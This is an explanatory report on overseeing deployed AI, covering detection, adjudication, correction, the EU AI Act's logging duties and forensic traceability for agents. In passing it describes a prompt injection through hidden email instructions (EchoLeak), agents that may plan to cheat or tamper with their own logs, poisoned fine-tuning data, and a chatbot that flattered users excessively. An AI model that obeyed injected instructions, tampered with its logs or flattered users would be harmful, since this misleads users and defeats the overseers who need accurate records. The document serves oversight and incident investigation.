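# Overseeing deployed AI: detecting failures, deciding contested cases and correcting the system

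## What an oversight loop is and what its parts do

Overseeing a deployed AI system means detecting when it goes wrong, deciding which of its disputed results were wrong, and correcting it so that the same mistake becomes rarer. These steps and a check that the correction worked make up an *oversight loop*, which repeats because the check is itself a form of detection. People in different jobs share this work, usually across more than one organisation. Computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers have written about it, mostly under the name "human oversight", and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires it for systems that could do serious harm.

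An AI system counts as deployed once someone uses it for real work. The system includes the trained model, the code that prepares its inputs, the thresholds that turn a score into a yes or a no, and the screen where staff read the result. A fault in any of these parts can produce a wrong answer.

Two organisations are normally responsible for such a system, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the AI Act's names for them. The *provider* develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The *deployer* uses it under its own authority. Baum and Laux point out that the deployer sets up, runs and inspects the system within a longer period in which the provider handles design and updates. A deployer with no access to the model can therefore inspect the system every week and still be running the same model a year later.

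In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency uses a vendor's model to decide who is eligible for a payment. The vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The model makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. In some of these cases the agency refuses people who qualify, and in others it pays people who don't. Nobody at the agency knows in advance which decisions are wrong.

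### Outputs and systems

An output is one result, such as a decision to refuse one person's claim. The system is whatever will produce the next 10,000 results. People who discuss AI errors often confuse the two, and the difference matters because one system produces many outputs.

Suppose caseworkers catch 50 of the model's 200 errors each month and *override* them, meaning they replace the output without changing the system. Over a year, the model makes 2,400 wrong decisions, of which caseworkers override 600 and 1,800 stand. The model still makes 200 errors a month after that. Now suppose instead that the vendor fixes a fault in how the model treats irregular earnings, which halves the error rate. The model then makes 1,200 wrong decisions a year, even if nobody overrides any of them.

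The vendor's fix is a *correction*, which means a change to the system, its use or its surroundings that makes the same kind of failure less likely. A correction can leave the model unchanged. For example, the agency could take people with irregular earnings out of the automated process and give their claims to staff.

### Detection, adjudication, correction

*Detection* means noticing that a system has failed or is working outside its boundary conditions, which are the inputs, users, settings and purposes for which someone tested and approved it. Detection only raises a suspicion. Suppose the agency installs monitoring software that flags 400 decisions a month, including 120 of the 200 wrong ones. The other 280 flagged decisions are correct. If nobody has the authority to sort the list, the monitoring does little good, because the agency can either reverse all 400 decisions, which spoils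 280 correct ones to repair 120, or leave the list in a queue.

Sorting the list is *adjudication*, an authoritative decision on whether a disputed output was wrong and what follows from that. Checking facts is often not enough to settle the dispute. Whether a refusal was wrong may depend on how the benefit rules treat a one-off payment from a relative, and the vendor's designers and the claimant's adviser may have read the rules differently. Somebody therefore needs a *mandate*, a written grant that says which cases they may decide, on what evidence, by what standard and with what effect.

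Adjudication without correction still helps the people whose cases come up, such as a claimant who receives a payment that was wrongly refused. But it does not change the model, so an adjudicator can uphold the same complaint every month for a year and the model will go on making the same mistake.

Correction also depends on detecting errors and deciding what they are. People wrongly refused a benefit complain, while people wrongly paid mostly keep quiet. If a vendor adjusts its model to the volume of complaints before anyone has established what the errors are, it may just loosen the threshold. Refusals and complaints then fall, while overpayments rise unnoticed. Unless someone measures the errors again afterwards, the agency will record this as a success.

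### The loop as a control system

The most developed model of this cycle comes from some twenty researchers who met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, in the summer of 2025. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough by itself.

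Their model has two parts, one wrapped around the other. The inner part, the task layer, holds the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation they work in. The outer part holds the overseers, their tools and their own organisation. The overseers run a control loop of the kind found in a thermostat, which acts, measures the effect and acts again. It has four steps, and Gaube and colleagues illustrate them with software that looks for bleeding in brain scans:

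- **Monitor.** A radiologist reads the scans alongside the software and notices false alarms and misses, while a dashboard shows the trends to a clinical safety officer.
- **Assess risk.** The radiologist judges whether an inaccurate result endangers this patient. The safety officer looks at the emerging pattern and its clinical consequences.
- **Decide.** The radiologist decides to override the result. A governance committee limits the software to certain groups of patients.
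- **Intervene.** The radiologist changes the report. The clinical lead suspends the software for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

Two loops run here at different speeds, one for individual patients and one for patterns across patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore split oversight into at least three layers. The right-hand column applies these layers to the benefits agency.

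| Layer | What overseers do there | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Watch single outputs and halt, modify or override them before harm occurs | A caseworker replaces a wrong refusal before the letter goes out |
| Systemic | Watch the task as a whole, and retrain or redesign the system or change how people use it | An analyst finds that errors cluster among people with irregular earnings, and the vendor retrains the model |
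| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual obligations | A compliance officer uses claimants' complaints to make the vendor act under its contract |

The layers are roles, so one person can hold several. Escalation connects them. An overseer who finds a risk they cannot deal with flags it to the layer that can.

The systemic layer is needed to detect patterns of error that individual caseworkers can't see. A caseworker who handles 200 files a month will meet about four wrong decisions, and each will look like a one-off. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer must pick out evidence of trouble from everything else on the screen. The relevant information has to reach the overseer, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Even an attentive, well-trained caseworker may fail at the first step, because the evidence is spread across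 thousands of files and the caseworker sees one at a time.

The four steps only partly match detection, adjudication and correction. Monitoring and risk assessment roughly correspond to detection. "Decide" means that an overseer chooses whether to act, and the loop has no separate step in which a claimant who disagrees gets a ruling from someone with a mandate. "Intervene" covers everything from fixing one output to redesigning the system. An organisation could therefore conscientiously run the real-time loop thousands of times without anything reaching the people who could retrain the model.

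Evidence for the framework is still at an early stage. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring case exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This shows that filling in the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but the four cases were not designed to test whether organisations that use it go on to prevent more harm.

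### What an overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. In an earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues give a way to tell when this has happened. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

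*Causal power* means that the overseer can actually change the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the recommendation and report problems to the provider. They call a stop button that does not work a pseudo-option, because it gives the overseer no power.

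*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what the risk is and which action would avert it. The knowledge can be incomplete as long as it suffices for the job.

*Self-control* means being able to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. If monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails, however good the controls are.

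*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and pushes down well-ranked applicants of colour uses power, knowledge and self-control to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so they summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". By this account, an agency that blames a caseworker for an error the caseworker could neither see nor stop wrongly treats the caseworker as responsible and the oversight as effective.

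The definition is deliberately loose. How much knowledge is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting" depend on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as an advantage. Because of it, the four conditions work well as questions to ask about an oversight arrangement but poorly as a way to measure one.

At the benefits agency, the 2% error rate most needs changing, and no single person meets all four conditions for changing it. The caseworker has causal power over individual outputs, because they can override a single decision, but has no power over the error rate. The vendor's engineer can change the error rate but has never seen a claimant's file. If the agency counts closed files and demands a written report for every override, the caseworker's intentions will also start to shift away from correcting errors. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must justify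 each override may stop overriding when they should.

Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for each person individually. They allow several people to share responsibility if each of them meets the conditions, but for simplicity they leave out the responsibility of groups. Their definition therefore doesn't cover most deployed systems, where one organisation has the knowledge and another has the power to act on it. Escalation has to pass that knowledge from the first organisation to the second. Even if every ingredient of effective oversight exists somewhere, the loop stays open when the caseworker's flag goes to an inbox that nobody at the vendor reads.

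### Whether oversight includes real-time control

Researchers disagree about what "oversight" covers, and this affects what an organisation can claim to have done. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish it from *control*. They start from writing on company boards, where control is the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action, and oversight is watching what others do without doing it oneself. For AI, they use control to mean operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, and works through detection, remedy and incentives. They worry that vague terms let firms pass off one as the other. Oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some control. For example, a team that attacks a system before release to find its weaknesses has prevented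 nothing until someone acts on what it found.

Much of the other literature uses "oversight" in nearly the opposite sense. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight typically includes authority to influence the system, for example by intervening during execution. They treat monitoring system performance and making engineering decisions as extra duties that an overseer may have, not as part of oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who similarly reads Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act as covering only oversight during use, by someone who can intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. Much of what Manheim and Homewood call control is therefore called oversight in European law.

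Timing does not reliably separate oversight from control. Manheim and Homewood themselves describe an "active oversight" in which people monitor in real time and step in. They also discuss a factory line with human quality control at the end. The inspectors are overseeing the line if the two are treated as separate systems, but are part of its control if they are treated as one. Manheim and Homewood accept that this choice is up to management, and ask management to document it.

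Baum and Laux offer a test that depends less on where one draws the boundary. They ask what would happen if the person did nothing. If the process would stall, as when a clerk must click "approve" before any payment goes out, the person is a gate and belongs to the process. If the process would continue but the person can still change its course, the person is a switch, and only a switch can be an overseer. This test is stricter than the view in Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), published three years earlier, which counted both the official who shapes a decision and the reviewer who later corrects it from system logs as overseers. The stricter test rightly excludes a clerk who approves everything unread. One person can still hold both roles, though Baum and Laux warn that the clerk's part in the process may take away the distance that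 oversight needs.

For switches, Baum and Laux focus on whether a person can act before the output takes effect. If the agency holds its refusals for three days while a reviewer checks them, that counts as real-time oversight with a delay. If the reviewer reads them after the letters have gone out, the review can only shape later decisions. The agency can also set limits in advance, such as a list of claim types that the model may not decide, and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux include all of these in the corrective role.

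Their broad reading is more useful here because an organisation can satisfy any of the narrow ones and still let failures take effect or recur. If oversight means only review after the fact, the agency can audit its records every quarter and let 600 wrong decisions take effect between audits. If it means only intervention during use, the agency can give every caseworker an override button without anyone having to ask why the model keeps making the same mistake. Manheim and Homewood's distinction is still useful for asking whether a single measure stops a failure or records one. They are also right that all forms of oversight depend on the ability to detect failures.

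### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, sets transparency duties for others and regulates general-purpose models. Its heaviest duties, which include logging and human oversight, fall on "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, or safety-related parts of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from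 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Under Article 113 of the *EU AI Act*, the other parts already apply. The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025 and the rest, including the transparency duties, on 2 August 2026. A new ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December 2026. The postponement does not cover the articles on monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents and an affected person's right to an explanation, or the authorities' powers to have a system suspended or withdrawn, so these formally apply too. But the monitoring, incident and explanation duties concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet, so these duties will have little practical effect before December 2027.

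Deciding who is eligible for public benefits is an Annex III use, so the invented agency would face the high-risk duties if it brought in a new system after they take effect on 2 December 2027. For a system already in service by then, the European Union applies the duties only once the design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Data protection law and national administrative law bind the agency throughout. The transition rule can discourage repairs. If fixing the 2% error rate takes a significant redesign, a vendor that does the work in 2028 must meet all the high-risk duties immediately, when it could have waited until August 2030 by leaving the fault alone. At 200 wrong decisions a month, the agency would make 8,800 between the start of December 2026 and August 2030.

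## What a deployed system must record so that a failure can be traced

To find out why the benefits agency's model gets 200 decisions a month wrong, an investigator has to start from what the system recorded at the time. A *log* is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a running system. It provides *traceability* if an investigator can use it to reconstruct how a particular outcome came about. Many logs don't make this possible. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that the tools engineers use to track their models mostly serve developers, and often leave out who approved a change and why.

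### One log entry, field by field

Suppose the agency's model gives every claim an eligibility score between 0 and 1, and the agency pays claims that score 0.60 or more. At 10:30 on 14 March the vendor installs a new version of the model. Twelve minutes later, a claim from someone with irregular earnings scores 0.58. The table shows a usable log entry for that decision and, for each field, a question that nobody could answer without it.

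| Field | Entry | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 10:42:07 UTC | Which benefit rules and rates applied at that moment? |
| System and model version | Eligibility service 4.2, model 2.7.1 | Which other claims did this model decide, and is it still running? |
| Configuration | Payment threshold 0.60; earnings averaged over three months | Did the model cause the refusal, or a setting around it? |
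| Input reference | Claim 88213, file version 3, with a fingerprint of the data | Did the model receive the wrong earnings, or mishandle the right ones? |
| Output | Refuse; reason code "earnings too high" | What did the system recommend before a caseworker touched the claim? |
| Confidence | 0.58 | Was this a borderline case or a clear refusal? |
| Human action | Caseworker 31 opened the file at 11:05:10 and confirmed at 11:05:50 | Did anyone look at the refusal before it took effect? |
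| Downstream effect | Letter went out 15 March; payment stopped 1 April | What did the refusal cost the claimant, and what does the agency owe? |

An investigator can work out the version from the time only if the clocks agree. If the vendor's clock runs fifteen minutes slow, the update really happened at 10:45 and the old model refused this claim. The entry itself should therefore include the version.

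It also lets the agency count errors separately for each version. Suppose an update halfway through the month raised the error rate from 1% to 3%. The old model made 50 mistakes in 5,000 decisions, and the new one made 150 in the next 5,000. With only the monthly total of 200 mistakes, or 2%, the agency could miss that the new model's error rate is three times the old one's.

A version number is most useful when it leads to other records. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank's investigators need to know which version was answering customers that day, which instructions and settings it ran with, which customers could use it, and who approved all this. In many organisations these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording every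 event in a system's life, from training to approval to later repairs, with the same identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. An investigator could then trace a refused claim to version 2.7.1, then to the tests the vendor ran on that version, and then to the person who approved its release.

The vendor also needs to record what changed between versions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model flattered users excessively. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An outsider who knew only the two version numbers couldn't have found it.

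The configuration needs its own field because behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. A language model's configuration includes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer supplies for every conversation. In May 2025, as Ezell and colleagues report, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log that held only the model version would not have recorded this change.

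The input field in the example holds a reference to the claimant's file, so the whole file isn't copied into the log. The log also records a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the data and that changes if the data change. If a clerk later corrects the earnings in claim 88213, the hash will show that the file no longer matches what the model received. The agency also has to keep version 3 of the file, because the hash can't restore the old figures.

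To trace a failure, an investigator needs the model's score, the threshold and the rules that combined them. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a payment that scores 0.72 in a fraud check and goes through because human review starts at 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, either the model scored it wrongly or the threshold was wrong for that kind of payment. Different subsystems often log the score, threshold and rules separately and keep them for different lengths of time. The score also isn't necessarily the probability that the model is right, since a model can give a score of 0.95 to a whole class of claims that it gets wrong.

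Even with better software, the human-action field can't show whether a caseworker gave a file real consideration. Solozobov concedes that a decision record cannot by itself distinguish a substantive override from a ceremonial one, and the same is true of a confirmation. The caseworker in the example spent forty seconds on the file. If caseworker 31 confirmed 300 refusals in a row at that pace, the agency would have good reason to ask what the caseworker was checking, but it couldn't find out from the log.

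The system must record the last field later, in a second entry that points back to the first. An entry made at 10:42 on 14 March cannot show that a payment stopped on 1 April, and editing it afterwards would destroy the evidence of what the agency knew when it decided.

### What changes when the system is an agent

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a browser or a database. Suppose the agency replaces its model with an agent. For each claim, the agent retrieves the benefit rules, looks up earnings in a tax database, uses a second model to check its reasoning and sends the letter. A wrong decision might now come from an outdated rule, a failed database query or an instruction hidden in an uploaded document. The entry in the table would record the refusal but none of these causes.

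Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, for example from its training data or the code connecting the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are observable slips in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad plan, and Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. One incident can involve all three. Better filtering of inputs would address a system factor, and blocking a malicious website would address a contextual one.

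To find out which causes apply, Ezell and colleagues say that investigators need three kinds of information:

- Activity logs, covering the inputs and outputs of every component. For the model, this means the system prompt, the user's request, any outside text it read, its written reasoning and its actions. The filters and connecting code need logs of their own.
- System documentation and access, including the exact version, a change log, and settings such as the random seed and the *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. After a severe incident, investigators may also need access to the model itself in order to re-create what happened.
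- Tool information, meaning which tools the agent had, how it got access to them, what it asked them to do, what came back, and what state they were in before and afterwards.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can establish without these records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From the public record, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software had failed to filter out the malicious text and the harmful output, but not whether the model had confused the hidden commands with the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning to determine which had happened, and the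 change log to judge whether the repair was adequate.

An agent's written reasoning may reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always reflect the process that produced the output. An investigator should treat it as a lead and check it against what the agent did.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of what to record for attacks on agents, based on the views of 23 experts. Many of the items come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened. The log should show which tools the agent could use and which it did use, with the arguments it passed and the responses it received. It should also show how much autonomy the designers intended and how much the agent had at the time. At the benefits agency, the design may require a caseworker to approve every refusal,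 but somebody may have switched approval off for small claims.

The same list includes everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory. An attacker can plant a false entry in one session, and the agent may not act on it until another session weeks later. The list also includes the chain of delegation, meaning who asked the agent to act and whose permissions it used at each step. Without this, the agency could not tell whether the agent opened a tax record with a caseworker's rights or with its own.

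No single organisation sees all these events. The second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides up the work. Developers build the logging and a way for users to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers adapt it to their setting, protect the logs and set up alerts based on them. Where several agents cooperate, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their separate logs consistent. At the agency, that could easily be a third company that neither the agency nor the vendor thinks of as responsible for records.

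### What investigators can conclude with full, partial or no access

What an investigator can conclude from even a good log depends on what else they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box access, which providers typically have, covers the model's internal parameters (its weights), its training data and the training process. Grey-box access, which deployers typically have, covers the logs, prompts, document stores and tool records, but not the model's internals. Black-box access, which outside regulators typically have, covers only the system's inputs and outputs.

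They illustrate the difference with an invented incident, in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data and reports this with high confidence. The firm can compare prompts, retrieved documents and tool records. It finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator builds an imitation of the model and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs.

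These confidence ratings are illustrative, and nobody has yet evaluated the workflow on a collection of real investigations. Even the provider's methods are less conclusive than "high confidence" suggests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that techniques for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and indicate a cause without proving it.

Their list of which evidence disappears first is more immediately useful. Working memory on the processor is lost first, since the next request may overwrite it. The full text that the model received for a request is usually lost as well, unless the system saves it. Logs last longer, document stores keep changing as people edit them, and weights and training data are the most stable. The people who first notice the harm usually can't get the stable evidence, because the provider holds it. By the time they start looking,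 the evidence closest to the event is usually gone. If a claimant complains three weeks after a refusal, the agency will have the text its agent read only if somebody decided beforehand to save it.

The agency also has to trust that "model 2.7.1" refers to the same model in March and in June. A vendor may update the model without changing its name, or retire it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model-version attestation*, which they describe as a missing capability. It would provide a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. Until it exists, an agency that tests the vendor's model in June to explain a refusal in March may be testing a different model.

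### Why a complete log may still not show the cause

Even if the agency's log records every step of the agent's work, it shows only the order of events. Ojewale and colleagues state that audit trails provide a chronology and not a causal explanation. To find a cause, an investigator has to run the agent again with one step changed and see whether the outcome changes.

Agents make this difficult because chance enters at every step. If the investigator changes step 1 and the result differs, the reason may be the change, or it may be that step 3 happened to come out differently this time. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works through the problem on a constructed chain of four steps, each of which yields a 0 or a 1:

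- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1, a retrieval, is a coin flip that affects the outcome.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies step 1 with a probability of 90% and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the run under investigation the steps came out as 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. Mahale measures the effect of a step by drawing it again at random many times:

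*Effect of a step = average outcome after redrawing the step − outcome of the original run*

The result depends on what the investigator does with the steps that come afterwards.

| Step | Role | Later steps re-run with fresh randomness | Later steps re-run with the original randomness | Later steps held at their original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
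| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call that executes the decision | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 0 makes step 1 flip its coin again, so step 1, step 3 and the outcome all average 0.5. The original outcome was 1, so the effect of step 0 is −0.50. Redrawing step 1 also gives an average outcome of 0.5 and an effect of −0.50. Step 0, which does nothing, therefore gets the same score as step 1, which decided the case. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so collecting more runs would not help.

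If the investigator instead reuses the original randomness, redrawing step 0 changes nothing else, so the outcome stays at 1 and the effect is 0. Redrawing step 1 gives 1 half the time, and the outcome stays at 1. The other half of the time it gives 0, step 3 copies the 0, and the outcome is 0. The average outcome is therefore 0.5, and the effect is −0.50. This distinguishes the decisive step from the two that don't affect the outcome.

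This works on about nine runs in ten. On the rest, step 3 reverses step 1 instead of copying it, so one of the two is always 1 and the other 0, and the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. Redrawing step 1 with the original randomness then gives an effect of exactly zero, as it would for a step with no influence. Fresh randomness also gives zero on these runs. An investigator can still detect the influence of step 1 by holding step 3 at its original value, which gives an effect of 0.25 in one direction or the other. This third method has a weakness on the other nine runs in ten, where step 3 copied the original retrieval. If the redrawn retrieval differs from the original, it no longer matches the value held at step 3, and the chain would produce such a mismatch only one time in ten.

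The exact zero is partly an artefact of the set-up, in which steps 1 and 3 count equally towards the outcome. It never appeared when Mahale tried five other weightings. Mahale kept the equal weighting as the worst case and doesn't know how often anything similar happens in a real system. If the investigator reuses the original randomness, a non-zero score shows that a step had influence, but a step that scores zero may still have had some.

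A step that comes out the same every time an investigator redraws it will also show an effect of zero, however important it is, because the test never changed it. The investigator therefore has to report how often the redrawn step differed from the original.

Whatever the log records, investigators must also choose how to identify the step responsible for a failure. An earlier method by Jaineet Shah picks the last step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which is where the outcome became inevitable. On 60 runs of this chain, it picked the tool call every time. Choosing the step with the largest effect under the original randomness instead finds the step that made the most difference, which was the retrieval in 52 of the 60 runs. At the benefits agency, the first method might identify the step that issued the refusal, and the second the step that fetched an outdated rule. Both findings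 could be correct, but the vendor would learn what to repair only from the second.

To re-run a case in this way, the investigator needs more than a list of events. Mahale sets out twelve requirements, of which these matter most for the replay:

- The order of the steps, which step used which other step's output, and the full inputs and outputs.
- The key from which each random choice came. The key must depend only on the run, the step and the number of the repetition. If it depends on the order of events, a changed run will use different random numbers, and the method turns into the fresh-randomness one without anyone noticing.
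- The state of any outside data the agent read, with the time of reading.
- The model version, the software and the hardware.
- Which tools an investigator can safely run again. Looking up a benefit rule twice does no harm, but paying a claimant twice does.

These records are needed even when the temperature is set to zero. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which running the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because the servers grouped requests differently as their load changed.

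All of this comes from a constructed chain, not a deployed system. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether a real system's logs point to the true causes, but had no live system to run it on. No provider has tried to meet the twelve requirements. The chain does show that a log can list every event correctly and still not be enough to find the cause, but it is not known how often this prevents real investigators from finding it.

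### What the AI Act and the logging standards ask for

European law requires much less. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and letting the deployer monitor its operation. Providers must keep these logs under Article 19, and deployers under Article 26(6), for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as public benefits.

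The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a benefits system decides what to log, within the three purposes. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the articles do not specify which fields to log for an agent's tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

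Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. If the vendor hosts the model, the agency runs the caseworkers' screens and a third company supplies the earnings data, each keeps its own part of the record and nobody has to keep all of it. Mahale also points out that providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, twenty times the minimum for logs. An investigator in 2035 could therefore read how the vendor designed the 2028 system but find no record of what it did.

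Technical standards could supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has cited under the Act, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. But Mahale found that the European Commission's request for a logging standard is only 32 words long and merely refers back to Article 12.

The standard written in response is prEN 18229-1, the first part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN sent the draft to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026, and Mahale reports that the consultation ran until 20 August. CEN forecasts publication for 30 May 2027, six months before the duties apply to Annex III uses such as public benefits. It is still a draft, so following it creates no legal presumption.

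According to a preview, the draft will go further than the Act in places. Providers would have to match the level of traceability to the hazards they have identified. Where harm is irreversible, they would have to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. But for the purposes of Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to verify that the system worked like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The refusal of claim 88213 could pass that test, because model 2.7.1 may have worked as the vendor sold it and still have been wrong about irregular earnings.

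The draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which sets out common capabilities and requirements and a model of the information logs should hold. National bodies voted on the 2025 draft of that standard between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. By May 2026, when CEN cited it, the standard had become a final draft, the last stage before publication.

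### Tampering, retention, cost and privacy

An organisation that caused a failure may have a reason to change its log. Ojewale and colleagues address this with a *hash chain*, in which each entry carries a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes the threshold in the March entry from 0.60 to 0.55, the hash no longer matches, and a program that recomputes the chain reports the first mismatch. Someone who controls the whole file could still recompute every later hash. The agency can guard against this by regularly registering the latest hash with an outside time-stamping service, which Ojewale and colleagues also mention.

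A hash chain protects a log entry only after it is written, and can't show that the entry was true or that nothing is missing. This matters more with agents because a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn. The logging software should therefore run where the agent can't change it.

The six-month minimum suits errors that people notice quickly, but overpayments bring few complaints, so the agency may find them only at an annual review. If it deletes logs after six months, it will have lost the logs for about 1,200 of the year's 2,400 wrong decisions by the time of the review. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the same problem for attacks that build up gradually. Mahale would keep logs for ten years, as long as the technical documentation is kept, but did not analyse whether data protection law would allow it.

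Storage is a minor problem for a simple model but a serious one for an agent. If an entry like the one in the table takes up 2 kilobytes, the agency's 10,000 decisions a month fill 20 megabytes. The random keys take up almost no extra space, but nobody can add them afterwards. Mahale's largest storage requirement is the probability of every *token*, or piece of a word, that the model could have chosen at each point. Saving these probabilities lets a re-run stay as close as possible to the original once the text has begun to differ. With 100,000 possible tokens at 2 bytes each, an agent that writes 1,000 tokens per claim would produce 200 megabytes for each claim and 2 terabytes a month. Mahale accepts summary statistics as a substitute, and says that leaving the probabilities out altogether makes the estimates less precise but not impossible.

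Privacy is the harder constraint on logging. EU data protection law includes a principle of *data minimisation*, under which an organisation may hold only the personal data its purpose requires. A full log of an agent's work on a benefits claim could contain medical letters, bank statements and family details, creating a second copy that someone could steal. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs are a target for attackers and need their own protection.

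Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the general log hold hashes and redacted summaries and point to fuller records under stricter access. Organisations can share records with each other in the same way. The vendor could give the agency a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with the model version and a hash. An auditor could later check that the two records belong together without the vendor handing over its files. The agency's staff need protection too, because a field that times caseworker 31's actions to the second can also be used to monitor that person's productivity. Ojewale and colleagues say that logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers, and that access to the logs should itself be logged.

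An organisation also need not disclose everything it stores. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and keeping the complete logs for investigators who request them. They recommend a default storage period that is extended when an investigation begins, and longer periods for riskier uses. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after violations of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to store nothing by default for some approved customers, which could make a full investigation impossible.

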